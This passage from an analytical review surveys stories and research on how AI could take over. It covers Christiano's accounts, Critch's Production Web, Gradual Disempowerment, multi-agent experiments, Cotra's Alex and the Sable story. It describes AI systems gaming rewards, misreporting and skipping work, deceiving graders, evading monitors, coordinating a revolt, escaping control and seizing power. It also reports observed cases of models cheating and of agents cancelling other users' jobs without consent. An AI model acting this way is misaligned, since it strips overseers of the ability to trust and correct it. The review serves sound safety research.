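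Christiano did not expect events to go this way. Compared with his expectations, alignment in the story is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three axes. These percentiles don't give the story's probability. If the axes were independent, between one in 1,000 and one in 125 futures would be at least as extreme on all three, but they aren't independent, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely.

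The story assumes that AI plans well enough over long periods that competitors have to use it. It also assumes that the world goes from slightly strange to unrecognisable in about three years, which felt a bit fast to Christiano. He thought a much slower takeoff would make the story significantly less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. The ending is the hardest part to believe, because the machines have learned to avoid anything that would ever show up as trouble and so have to seize every important sensor without leaving a trace in any report. If the machines had learned some other goal, they would usually turn on people earlier and could do it with less effort.

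### What readers objected to

In the discussion below the story, several readers doubted that events would get as far as the story's ending. One thought the least plausible part was how competent society was. Christiano had already said he was sceptical of that too, and could imagine stories in which AI commits widespread fraud, people shout at each other, and the mechanisms for correcting mistakes break down much earlier. So this objection makes the plot less likely without making catastrophe less likely. The same reader asked why there was no war. Christiano said he was mostly extending the recent trend, and accepted that seventy years without a major war might have been luck.

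Another reader asked why no inspector AI would earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the sensors. Christiano replied that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in terms people understood, developers would already have trained some systems to do that. The plan therefore can't look clearly bad to people even after someone points out every catch. It might rely on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on new AI systems that people can judge only from predictions about them. He conceded that this was one of the main ways the story was gloomier than his real expectations. He expected events to become that incomprehensible eventually, but he thought AI would probably have time to solve alignment first, or to help people reorganise the world.

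Christiano imagines the machines competing all the time, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would. But many of them benefit when people are deluded, so they tend to bring that about, with or without an explicit agreement. He insisted that each machine is misaligned, whereas Andrew Critch, whose own story had prompted Christiano to publish this one, put more weight on competition.

The reader also objected that AI-written propaganda would drive people mad long before the sensors fell. Christiano answered that the AI in the story is still aligned well enough to defend its users. Automated systems would read most messages first and warn the recipient about their intended effect. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so a defender with equally good AI could keep up. The reader then described a harder case, a seemingly normal conversation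 about ethics that an AI has optimised to lead to one conclusion. If nobody knows which kinds of philosophical reasoning are reliable, the defender can't point to an error. Christiano mostly set this case aside because the story takes little calendar time and he hoped people would put off big moral questions until the rapid change was over. That is a fair reply about the story's plot, but it leaves open how people would reason safely later.

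Readers also asked why safety researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano said that they do, and that the story's AI systems were built with those methods or better ones, but he wasn't sure this would change the main dynamic. This is a thin answer, since much depends on whether such help works. He was more open to the suggestion that AI negotiators could arrange an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology. He didn't think this was infeasible, and said it might be the easiest way to avoid the failure.

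### Why the systems might turn together

Christiano returned to the problem of timing in a February 2023 talk to other researchers, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He described what he then saw as the most likely route to catastrophe. AI again runs factories, investment firms and data centres, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. He thought it quite likely that all these systems together could take over if they wanted to. He expected this to be true even in futures that go well, so the outcome depends on whether they want to.

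One reason they might is reward hacking, a kind of specification gaming in which the system corrupts the measurements that decide its reward. Flattery is a mild case. A system that writes code might break the tests people use to check it, or write false logs. It might replace the software engineers use to connect to a server, so that nobody can find out what happened. In the most extreme case, if AI systems disempower humanity, nobody can ever lower their scores.

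An audience member asked why a system would keep moving on to more dangerous tricks. Christiano agreed that it probably wouldn't escalate steadily, because every half-measure that people detect earns a low reward. Punishment might instead teach the system to do nothing bad, or only to do nothing bad that people could detect and punish. The story depends on which of these the system learns, and Christiano didn't know which it would be. The other reason a system might want to take over is deceptive alignment, and he thought that having two possible routes made the overall concern more plausible than one alone would.

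Christiano compared the timing of an AI takeover to that of a revolt. As long as a takeover can't succeed, people and other AI systems will stop any AI that tries it. Once a joint takeover could succeed, it makes sense for each system to take part only if the others do. Two situations are then stable. Either every system expects the others to stay loyal and does the same, or every system expects a revolt and joins it. A war could set off a revolt by making it harder for people to notice problems and intervene. A few early defections could also set one off if other systems took them as a sign that people were losing control.

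This fills the gap in part II, provided the most capable systems all share the same flaw. That is plausible if developers train them in similar ways. If only some had the flaw, the rest would help people put down the revolt.

Christiano called these outcomes fairly plausible, in the "tens of percent". If the problem was real, he expected clear evidence in advance, at least in laboratories. But he worried that if developers responded to a small failure by simply training the system not to repeat it, they might teach it that any misbehaviour has to be big enough to succeed. He also doubted that a shocking incident would make people stop. He predicted that companies would carry on developing language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family.

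### Work that looks better than it is

By 2026, people were delegating long pieces of work to AI and could see how often the result was worse than it looked. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models seemed to be improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially where results are hard to check.

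The researcher asked Opus 4.5, for example, to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. When the researcher asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. On very difficult tasks, models quite often cheated without making this clear.

Using a second copy of the model as a reviewer helped only to a limited extent. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that a model had achieved something when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' scores could be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs with cheating achieved less but looked better.

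This closely resembles the early steps of part I. Redwood Research thinks the main cause is how companies grade hard-to-check work in training, which teaches the models to pursue apparent success. The trouble with reviewers is also relevant to Christiano's claim that machines with proxies of their own are left to correct proxies. But the researcher sees a jumble of habits in the models and no coherent hidden goal, so this is hardly evidence for the influence-seekers of part II.

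It is also one person's impression. The researcher often ran models unattended on tasks near the limit of the models' abilities, and says this makes such failures more common than in ordinary use. The researcher also detected the failures, which the people in Christiano's story eventually can't do.

The predictions in the post are a better test of part I. Companies lose money when their products cheat, so they have a reason to fix whatever customers notice. The researcher gave about a 70 per cent chance that, on comparable tasks, the problem would be greatly reduced within a year or no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would practically disappear. The researcher thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even human experts disagree. If the problem shrinks on the first kind of task but persists on the second, AI will have improved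 fastest where people can measure success, as Christiano expected in 2019. If AI improves just as quickly on work that is hard to check, part I will look much weaker.

Redwood Research also connects this behaviour to the 2021 story. A model that seeks apparent success on one task could come to seek it over longer periods and wider areas. It could start tampering with whatever people will later use to judge it, which could end in takeover if the model is capable enough.

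### The 2026 account

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, and then spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

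This story starts inside an AI company. Christiano says his main short-term worry is that AI development will be automated, as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). As AI does more of the research, more and better labour goes into improving AI, and progress speeds up. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that a rapid run of such improvements would quite likely produce systems their developers can't control, and that companies and governments may not notice in time.

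*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines what could happen next. A swarm of AI agents working inside the company gains effective control of it and copies itself out, much like the break-in at Hugging Face but on a far larger scale. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

In the lectures, Christiano explained why a government might fail to respond. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If the government tried to shut it down, people in the street might not know whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government or company abusing its power.

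Theft makes it harder to stop earlier, because if developers build something dangerous and pause, a rival state could steal it and carry on. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share this view.

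He gave several probabilities, for different outcomes and on different conditions:

| Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Current path, with no slowing | About one in three |
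| AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About a coin flip |
| Misalignment stops people living normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | One year | None stated | Perhaps 20% |

The one-year figures for takeover and superintelligence come from Patel, and the coin flip comes from Wells. The 20 per cent figure, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, covers more than takeover, so it doesn't contradict the 10 per cent. "Nearer 10 than 1" is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and headlines that give it as 10 per cent make it sound more exact than it was. If a takeover within the year requires superintelligence, the two figures for development without slowing imply that superintelligence would lead to takeover well over 30 per cent of the time.

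Wilkins argues that Christiano's seat on the board undermines his warning. The seat may be a reason to question Christiano's choices, but it doesn't affect the steps of his story.

The step to physical power is harder to believe here than in the earlier stories. In the 2019 and 2021 stories, machines already ran the factories and the armed forces when they turned on people. Here they start with computers and have to gain physical power within months, so their human allies and the confusion about who is responsible matter much more. Patel says Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. The story also needs research to speed up very sharply, but Christiano thinks it more likely than not that superintelligence will take longer than a year.

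### What changed after 2019

The biggest change is in how fast Christiano expects the transition to happen. In 2021 he guessed that the move from a slightly strange world to an unrecognisable one would take 3 to 30 years. Gibbs reports that in the 2026 lectures Christiano described AI going from relatively moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Constantin writes that the reasons Christiano gave for changing his view included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results show that AI can do original research. But a proof is easier to check than most research, so they are weaker evidence about fields where nobody can quickly tell whether an idea is good.

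He also thinks some of the advance evidence he hoped for in 2023 has arrived. Wells quotes him as saying in the first lecture that recent months had brought roughly what people might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

The setting has moved from the whole economy to a single company. Mowshowitz finds the 2026 picture remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano allowed for this setting in 2019, when he wrote that if takeoff were fast enough, the same basic problems would play out inside an AI laboratory. But the change affects who could prevent the catastrophe. In the 2021 story, millions of people live with the problem for years, and voters, regulators and rival companies all have chances to act. In the 2026 story, the staff of a few companies have most of those chances, which is partly why Christiano wants them to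 slow down now.

The mechanism in Christiano's stories has changed least. Reward hacking, one of the two motives in the 2023 talk, is still among the problems he discusses with Patel. The fork from that talk also remains. It is now harder to tell which way a system has gone because AI systems can become aware that people are testing them, as Gibbs quotes him saying.

In 2021, Christiano thought AI would probably have time to help solve alignment. According to Patel, Christiano now thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope is that AI systems find a solution while rapidly improving themselves.

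## Telling how competition alone leads to disaster

In Christiano's stories, people lose control because individual machines pursue the wrong goals. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks humanity could die out without any one machine or person being mainly to blame. He tells several such stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021).

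### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Software companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels. Firms that hold back fall behind their competitors, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.

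Automated firms make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Mining, construction, property and utility companies form a "production web" with factories whose robots can build almost anything, and together they need nothing from firms outside the web. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years most of these firms have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

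Each firm now roughly maximises production in its own sector, although its real objectives are encoded in a trained network that nobody can interpret. Goods are cheap and plentiful. Banks run by humans are too slow, so the firms pay each other in digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the payments. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Lawyers can't show any harm, because harm under competition law is judged by consumer welfare, which is high.

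Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until nobody can survive.

### Swapping the parts

Critch calls the cause of this ending a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member, and Critch thinks the same could be true of AI. Fixing or shutting down one company's system would achieve less than changing the conditions under which all companies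 compete, and it might also be harder.

A process like this usually has a control loop that keeps it on course. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which eliminates companies that produce more slowly than their rivals. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, explains such outcomes by the structure of the market. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators, before asking what any particular firm did.

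The definition implies that a writer can test a story by changing who does what, or in which order, and checking whether the ending stays the same. Critch tries this with the order of automation. In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and the story ends the same way.

He also changes what the banks do. In the first version the firms bypass them. Suppose instead that the banks adapt:

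1. Some banks automate, and the firms in the web move their accounts to them.
2. Regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and how society benefits.
3. Some countries ask for less, in order to attract the firms, and their economies boom.
4. Stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.
5. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but this would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

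Resources then run down as before. The story depends on the banks and regulators eventually falling behind, but not on how or when they do, so better auditing would not be enough to prevent this ending.

The test also works on stories about war. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers retaliate because they are under public orders to do so. Everyone dies in both versions, so putting a human in charge of the decision gives no protection if that person has the same instructions as the machine.

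Such swaps show which details the ending doesn't depend on, but not that the ending is likely, because the author chooses the swaps and decides what follows from them. A different swap would prevent the ending of the Production Web. If the largest economies agreed on common reporting rules and shut out firms that evaded them, countries could no longer attract the firms by requiring less reporting. The story therefore needs a reason why governments fail to agree.

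One admirer of the post, who has every researcher they mentor study it, also questioned Critch's assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, they argued, and customers may object to automation.

### Critch and Christiano on where the fault lies

Christiano doubted that competition alone could produce this ending. In the comments on the post, he asked why any firm would aim at production if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned firm would also automate, join the same network and invest nearly everything it earned. Competition may determine how much firms produce, but not what their owners do with the proceeds. At some point in the story the owners stop receiving anything, and Christiano wanted to know which decision by which machine causes this. He also thought that if food and oxygen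 ran short, aligned machines would work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity.

Critch answered with the example of a board that regularly meets its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the machine to act without them. It follows their instructions throughout, though it may warn them that its decisions will drift away from what they want, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes all the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

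Critch therefore treats alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano considered this a plain case of misalignment, because alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of system, one that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting ever further from what they really want.

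They also disagreed about how much a firm loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it loses very little. He gave the example of someone who saves 95 per cent of their income while everyone else saves 99 per cent. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that person's share of it has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which slightly strengthens his point.

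Critch accepted that preserving human values is only a small disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ruthless firms could gain a decisive lead early on. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture devoted to efficiency builds automated companies that make the country stronger, and the other country copies it. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other better than the countries do.

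Christiano asked, as a concrete case, why American widget makers would share their know-how with Chinese ones, when firms that gave it away would lose to firms that sold it. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But the story depends on the monopolies being better at making deals than governments with equally good AI, and Critch's suggestion doesn't explain why they would be.

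Another participant suggested that the two men had different kinds of check-in in mind. If a small team can fix a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that no company can spare the time. If fixing it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the system is badly misaligned and Christiano's description fits better.

Shah thought that Critch's story and Christiano's 2021 story each needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people got much better at either one. That seems right for the Production Web, where competition leads boards to give up their check-ins and misalignment makes this fatal. Critch and Christiano disagreed about what additional researchers should do. Critch wanted them to study how AI-run companies and countries could strike bargains, while Christiano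 thought progress would be easier on alignment.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar threat model without telling a story. For AI development, it assumes only that AI improves step by step until it does almost every job better or more cheaply than people, with no sudden jump and no AI systems conspiring to seize power.

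The risk model by Kulveit and colleagues begins with why societies serve people. One reason is that people steer society deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which the researchers think matters more, is that economies, cultures and states have never been able to function without people.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. People earn money by working, and firms make what those people want to buy. If AI replaces human labour, most of that money stops reaching workers, and firms have less reason to make things for them. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not show that workers were safe.

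Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. This limit weakens if AI systems also create, spread and consume culture. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

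States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Automated forces might also fire on a crowd when human soldiers could refuse. But Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, so revenue from other sources doesn't by itself make a government unaccountable. Even Norway, though, needs people to run its offices and its army, as every state has so far.

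Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to protect people from the others often just moves the problem. Suppose people lose their wages, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens then depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI media, it gains power over what they read and watch. Giving voters more power over the state would help with that, but would leave the state more exposed to whatever the media have led voters to believe. Meanwhile, the companies can spend part of their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising against any limits.

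People might end up rich but with almost no say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for, taxing the revenue it generates and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to help only temporarily, because countries that hold AI back will fall behind those that don't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

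Critch has become more worried too. In the 2021 discussion, he gave at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power. In 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues quote him, he gave a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually hand over control after AGI arrives and die out as a result.

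### Would aligned AI prevent it?

The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles Christiano's objection to Critch. If AI systems tell their users the truth and do what they ask, they would warn shareholders and politicians who want to keep their power about any arrangement that was going to take it away. Those people would then choose a different arrangement, and they could do so out of self-interest, without any agreement among themselves. Power might still end up with a handful of people, but that is a different catastrophe from everyone losing it.

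One critic asked for a simple caricature in which every step is plausible and the world ends up in a state that no human wants, rather than controlled by shareholders or a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues describe many pressures but don't connect them in such a story. Critch's story has a plot, but it leaves out the decision that Christiano asked about.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from powerful AI. It also argues that aligned AI could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake.

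Defenders reply that good advice is not enough. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. Governments have had detailed reports on climate change for decades and still do too little about it. An AI that does what its user wants may have to go along with a user who doesn't want to hear a warning.

A second reply appeals to competition between two teams, each made up of people and AI. One team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The defender who proposed this example expects the first team to win and its people to lose control of it. A critic answered that the second team's AI can use all the same strategies and let its people decide what to do with what it gains. Feeding everyone costs only about 1 per cent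 of world output. Another participant pointed out that living as comfortably as people do today takes nearly all of today's output. Looking after people properly would therefore take a small share of output only once the economy had grown many times over, and people could lose a great deal before then.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue sincerely for them, while other humans in the city care only about their own growth and security. The representatives can see what is happening, but their ability to stop it depends on how much power they have in the city, and loyalty to the monkeys doesn't by itself give them any.

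The objection considerably weakens the claim that everyone could lose control while every AI faithfully served its user. It has less force against the version in which AI systems are only roughly aligned and competition pushes people to rely on them anyway, which is also easier to believe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

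### Experiments with groups of agents

By 2026 researchers could observe how groups of AI agents behaved. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share something. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually running each scenario 20 times. They compared a single "coordinator" that served everyone with teams of agents that could message each other.

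In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers ask their agents to finish jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that is too small for all of them. In another, four programmers share a few testing machines and can't all get their fixes into a software release. In the third, urgent patients call a clinic that is already full, so each booking means moving somebody else's appointment. Claude Opus 5 did worse as a team in all three, although extra instructions or an additional agent to lead the team closed most or all of the gap:

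| Setting | Measure | Team | Coordinator | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing jobs | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | Above the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

The fourth setting involved group meal orders and travel bookings in which one person had a special request. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. The agent placing the order had often not yet read the message about the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they reran them without the block.

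These results support one of Critch's points, that a group can do badly even when each agent is trying to help its own user. Similarly, earlier work that Paliskara and colleagues cite found that teams of agents running simulated consulting and software firms were more effective but less aligned than single agents.

The way the teams failed fits his story less well. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) also found agents taking too little of a shared resource, whereas the firms in the Production Web take too much.

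OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. But the score measures the total value of all users' jobs, so this doesn't show that interfering helps an agent's own user.

A few sentences of instruction were enough for the clinic teams to outperform the coordinator, which suggests that some coordination failures are easy to fix. But this fix requires someone who can instruct every agent, and Paliskara and colleagues note that a team lead may not be available where agents from different users meet. Rival companies and countries are in the same position.

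The study has other limits. AI systems helped write the scenarios. Claude models judged whether an agent had consent, and no one checked their judgements against human ones, although the main scores came directly from the logs. The coordinator also starts with an advantage in some settings because it receives every user's request.

The most important limit of these experiments as a test of Critch's story is that no agent can grow or go out of business. His control loop depends on faster producers expanding and slower ones disappearing over many rounds. A closer test would include this, then swap the agents' roles to see whether people lost out every time. It would take a lot of computation, since a team of Opus 5 agents already uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) in a single pass through 74 of the scenarios.

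## Telling how one AI is trained and then takes over

Some failure stories follow a single AI from training to takeover. Unlike the Production Web, which doesn't require any one machine to seek power, these stories have to explain why ordinary training would give the AI a reason to turn on the people who trained it. The most detailed is Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), in which a company called Magma trains a model called Alex, puts many copies of it to work on scientific research, and loses control of them. Cotra describes the training at length, whereas Joseph Carlsmith's list of premises about power-seeking AI leaves open how people come to build the dangerous system.

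### Three assumptions and five steps

Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if three things are true:

- Companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can, and they don't stop before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks scales far. By training bigger networks on harder tasks, with much the same methods, companies get models that can do scientific research on their own.
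- Safety effort is naive. Companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She finds the assumption about scaling plausible enough to examine. She adopts the other two without endorsing them, to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover.

Alex works at an ordinary computer, seeing the screen and pressing keys. It learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at work, and finally to earn rewards on tasks such as maths puzzles, games, programming and business advice. Human judges supply much of the reward. Developers already used all these techniques in 2022, though on easier tasks.

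| Step | What it follows from |
|---|---|
| 1. Alex becomes competent and behaves well as far as people can tell | Naive safety effort, because Magma corrects only the bad behaviour it can detect |
| 2. Alex learns to make creative long-term plans | Scaling, and also racing, because Magma wants a model that can do this |
| 3. Alex understands how people train and grade it | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. Alex appears safe but cheats when cheating earns more reward | Steps 1 to 3, and naive safety effort, which leaves some cheating profitable |
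| 5. Alex seizes control once people can no longer supervise it | Steps 1 to 4, and racing, because Magma keeps making Alex more powerful |

In *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's team treats racing mainly as the reason why warning shots and remedies don't stop the later steps.

Cotra calls the understanding in step 3 "situational awareness". She thinks the fact that Alex is a machine learning model would be as obvious to it as the fact that objects fall when dropped. Alex would know its graders' biases at least as well as a junior lawyer knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects promotion. Magma has little reason to hide any of this, since AI research is one of the jobs it wants Alex to do.

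Step 4 is what Cotra calls "playing the training game". Graders sometimes prefer a false answer they believe to a true one they don't. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more reward by keeping quiet about the Earth going round the Sun. Magma can hire more careful graders, ask Alex to explain itself, or set traps for it, and Cotra expects all of these to improve its everyday behaviour. But Alex then gets the most reward by satisfying the better graders and working out which situations are traps. Honesty can at most earn as much reward as the training game, and only if Alex never meets a situation in training where it can see that dishonesty would earn more.

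In the lab, this does little harm. After deployment, perhaps a million copies of Alex do research much faster than people can, including work on better chips and better versions of Alex. Magma's staff can follow these changes about as well as someone from 1700 could follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since, so they can judge only crude results, such as whether profits are rising. Eventually Alex can get more reward by seizing the computers that record its reward than by doing what people want. It then has to stop people from taking the computers back.

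Alex may have learned to want something other than reward. Cotra thinks freedom from human control would serve almost any such goal. She allows that Alex could want to help people, but it would still have had to play the training game as well as it could to keep its reward high in the lab. It would behave there as it would with any other goal, so training would not particularly favour wanting to help people.

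Like Christiano, Cotra worries about punishing a failed attempt, because she expects it to teach Alex patience.

### Gaps in Cotra's argument

Magma trains Alex to maximise its reward up to the end of the current episode, a single stretch of work. A system that learned exactly this goal would not care what happened afterwards. Alex would have reason to take over only if the episode were long enough for a takeover to increase its reward before the end, or if it had come to care about later episodes too. Shah's doubts about week-long training tasks are based on the same point. A similar problem arises in the version where Alex has some other goal, because a goal limited to the present task gives it little reason to seek permanent power.

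Some people suggested to Cotra that honesty might be simpler to learn, so that training would settle on it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She thought it dangerous to rely on this, because it requires deep learning to be powerful enough to transform the world but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward.

Cotra didn't expect events to follow this story closely. She thought it more likely that progress would be slower, that many specialised models would share the work, and that companies would keep training models while customers used them, but she believed the argument would mostly still apply. DeepMind's team agreed that she had made a strong case under pessimistic but not implausible assumptions. They thought some details were unnecessary, including the training method, since anything that produces a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. They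 also pointed out that a company could release copies of Alex in stages.

### Ngo's phases and Soares's leap

Richard Ngo, who was then at OpenAI, divided training into three phases. In the first, a network learns to plan towards goals. In the second, it becomes aware of its situation and starts to pursue misaligned goals deceptively. In the third, it becomes too capable for people to supervise, and its goals develop into seeking power. In his account, the goals that last are those that were rewarded across many tasks. These include honesty and obedience, but also sounding persuasive and gathering resources. Ngo expected companies to train on longer and longer tasks, which partly fills the gap in Cotra's story. DeepMind's team found no clear justification for putting the phases in that order.

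In the 2025 revision of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann base their argument on three properties of an AI instead of phases: gaming rewards while aware of its situation, having misaligned goals that reach beyond training, and seeking power. They cite an experiment in which an agent had to collect keys to open boxes. In training there were more boxes than keys. When researchers gave it more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, although keys had only been a means to a reward. Ngo worries that money or influence could become a goal in the same way.

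Nate Soares argued in 2022 that a system's abilities will generalise further than its alignment. False beliefs and bad plans cause failures in any situation, so a system has some pressure to correct them, but nothing comparable corrects its goals. When it becomes able to handle situations far from its training, it may therefore stay competent but stop behaving well. Unlike Alex, which deceives its trainers long before it acts, Soares's system could be sincerely well behaved until that point, so even a perfect lie detector might give no warning.

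The likelihood of takeover depends heavily on how suddenly AI becomes superintelligent. In the discussion of *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, one commenter thought takeover looked about a third as likely in a world with three years of near-human AI before obvious superintelligence.

### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares put the leap into a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that contains the virus parable. A company runs a new model called Sable overnight on an enormous number of processors to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems. Sable doesn't reason in English, so nobody can easily read its thoughts. During the night it works out its situation and arranges its work so that later training won't remove the goals it has developed. It later escapes the company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and releases the virus.

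Compared with Cotra's story, this one adds an AI that protects its goals from its trainers and a more detailed route from computers to physical power. But the story itself gives little reason why one night's computing should produce such a leap. It also assumes that Sable's goals are alien to people, which the book argues elsewhere, largely by analogy with evolution.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that its argument requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book hardly defends. Without the jump, she argued, developers could learn from the failures of weaker systems. The philosopher William MacAskill rejected the analogy with evolution, because developers can test a system in many situations and retrain it. He added that a system with slightly wrong goals need not want to take over. Scott Alexander's review was much more favourable to the main argument,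 but he too was unconvinced by the technical leap that starts the Sable story. The objection about a sudden jump is weaker against Cotra's argument. Her story also has a fast takeoff, but Alex's motives form gradually throughout its training.

### Gaming the score

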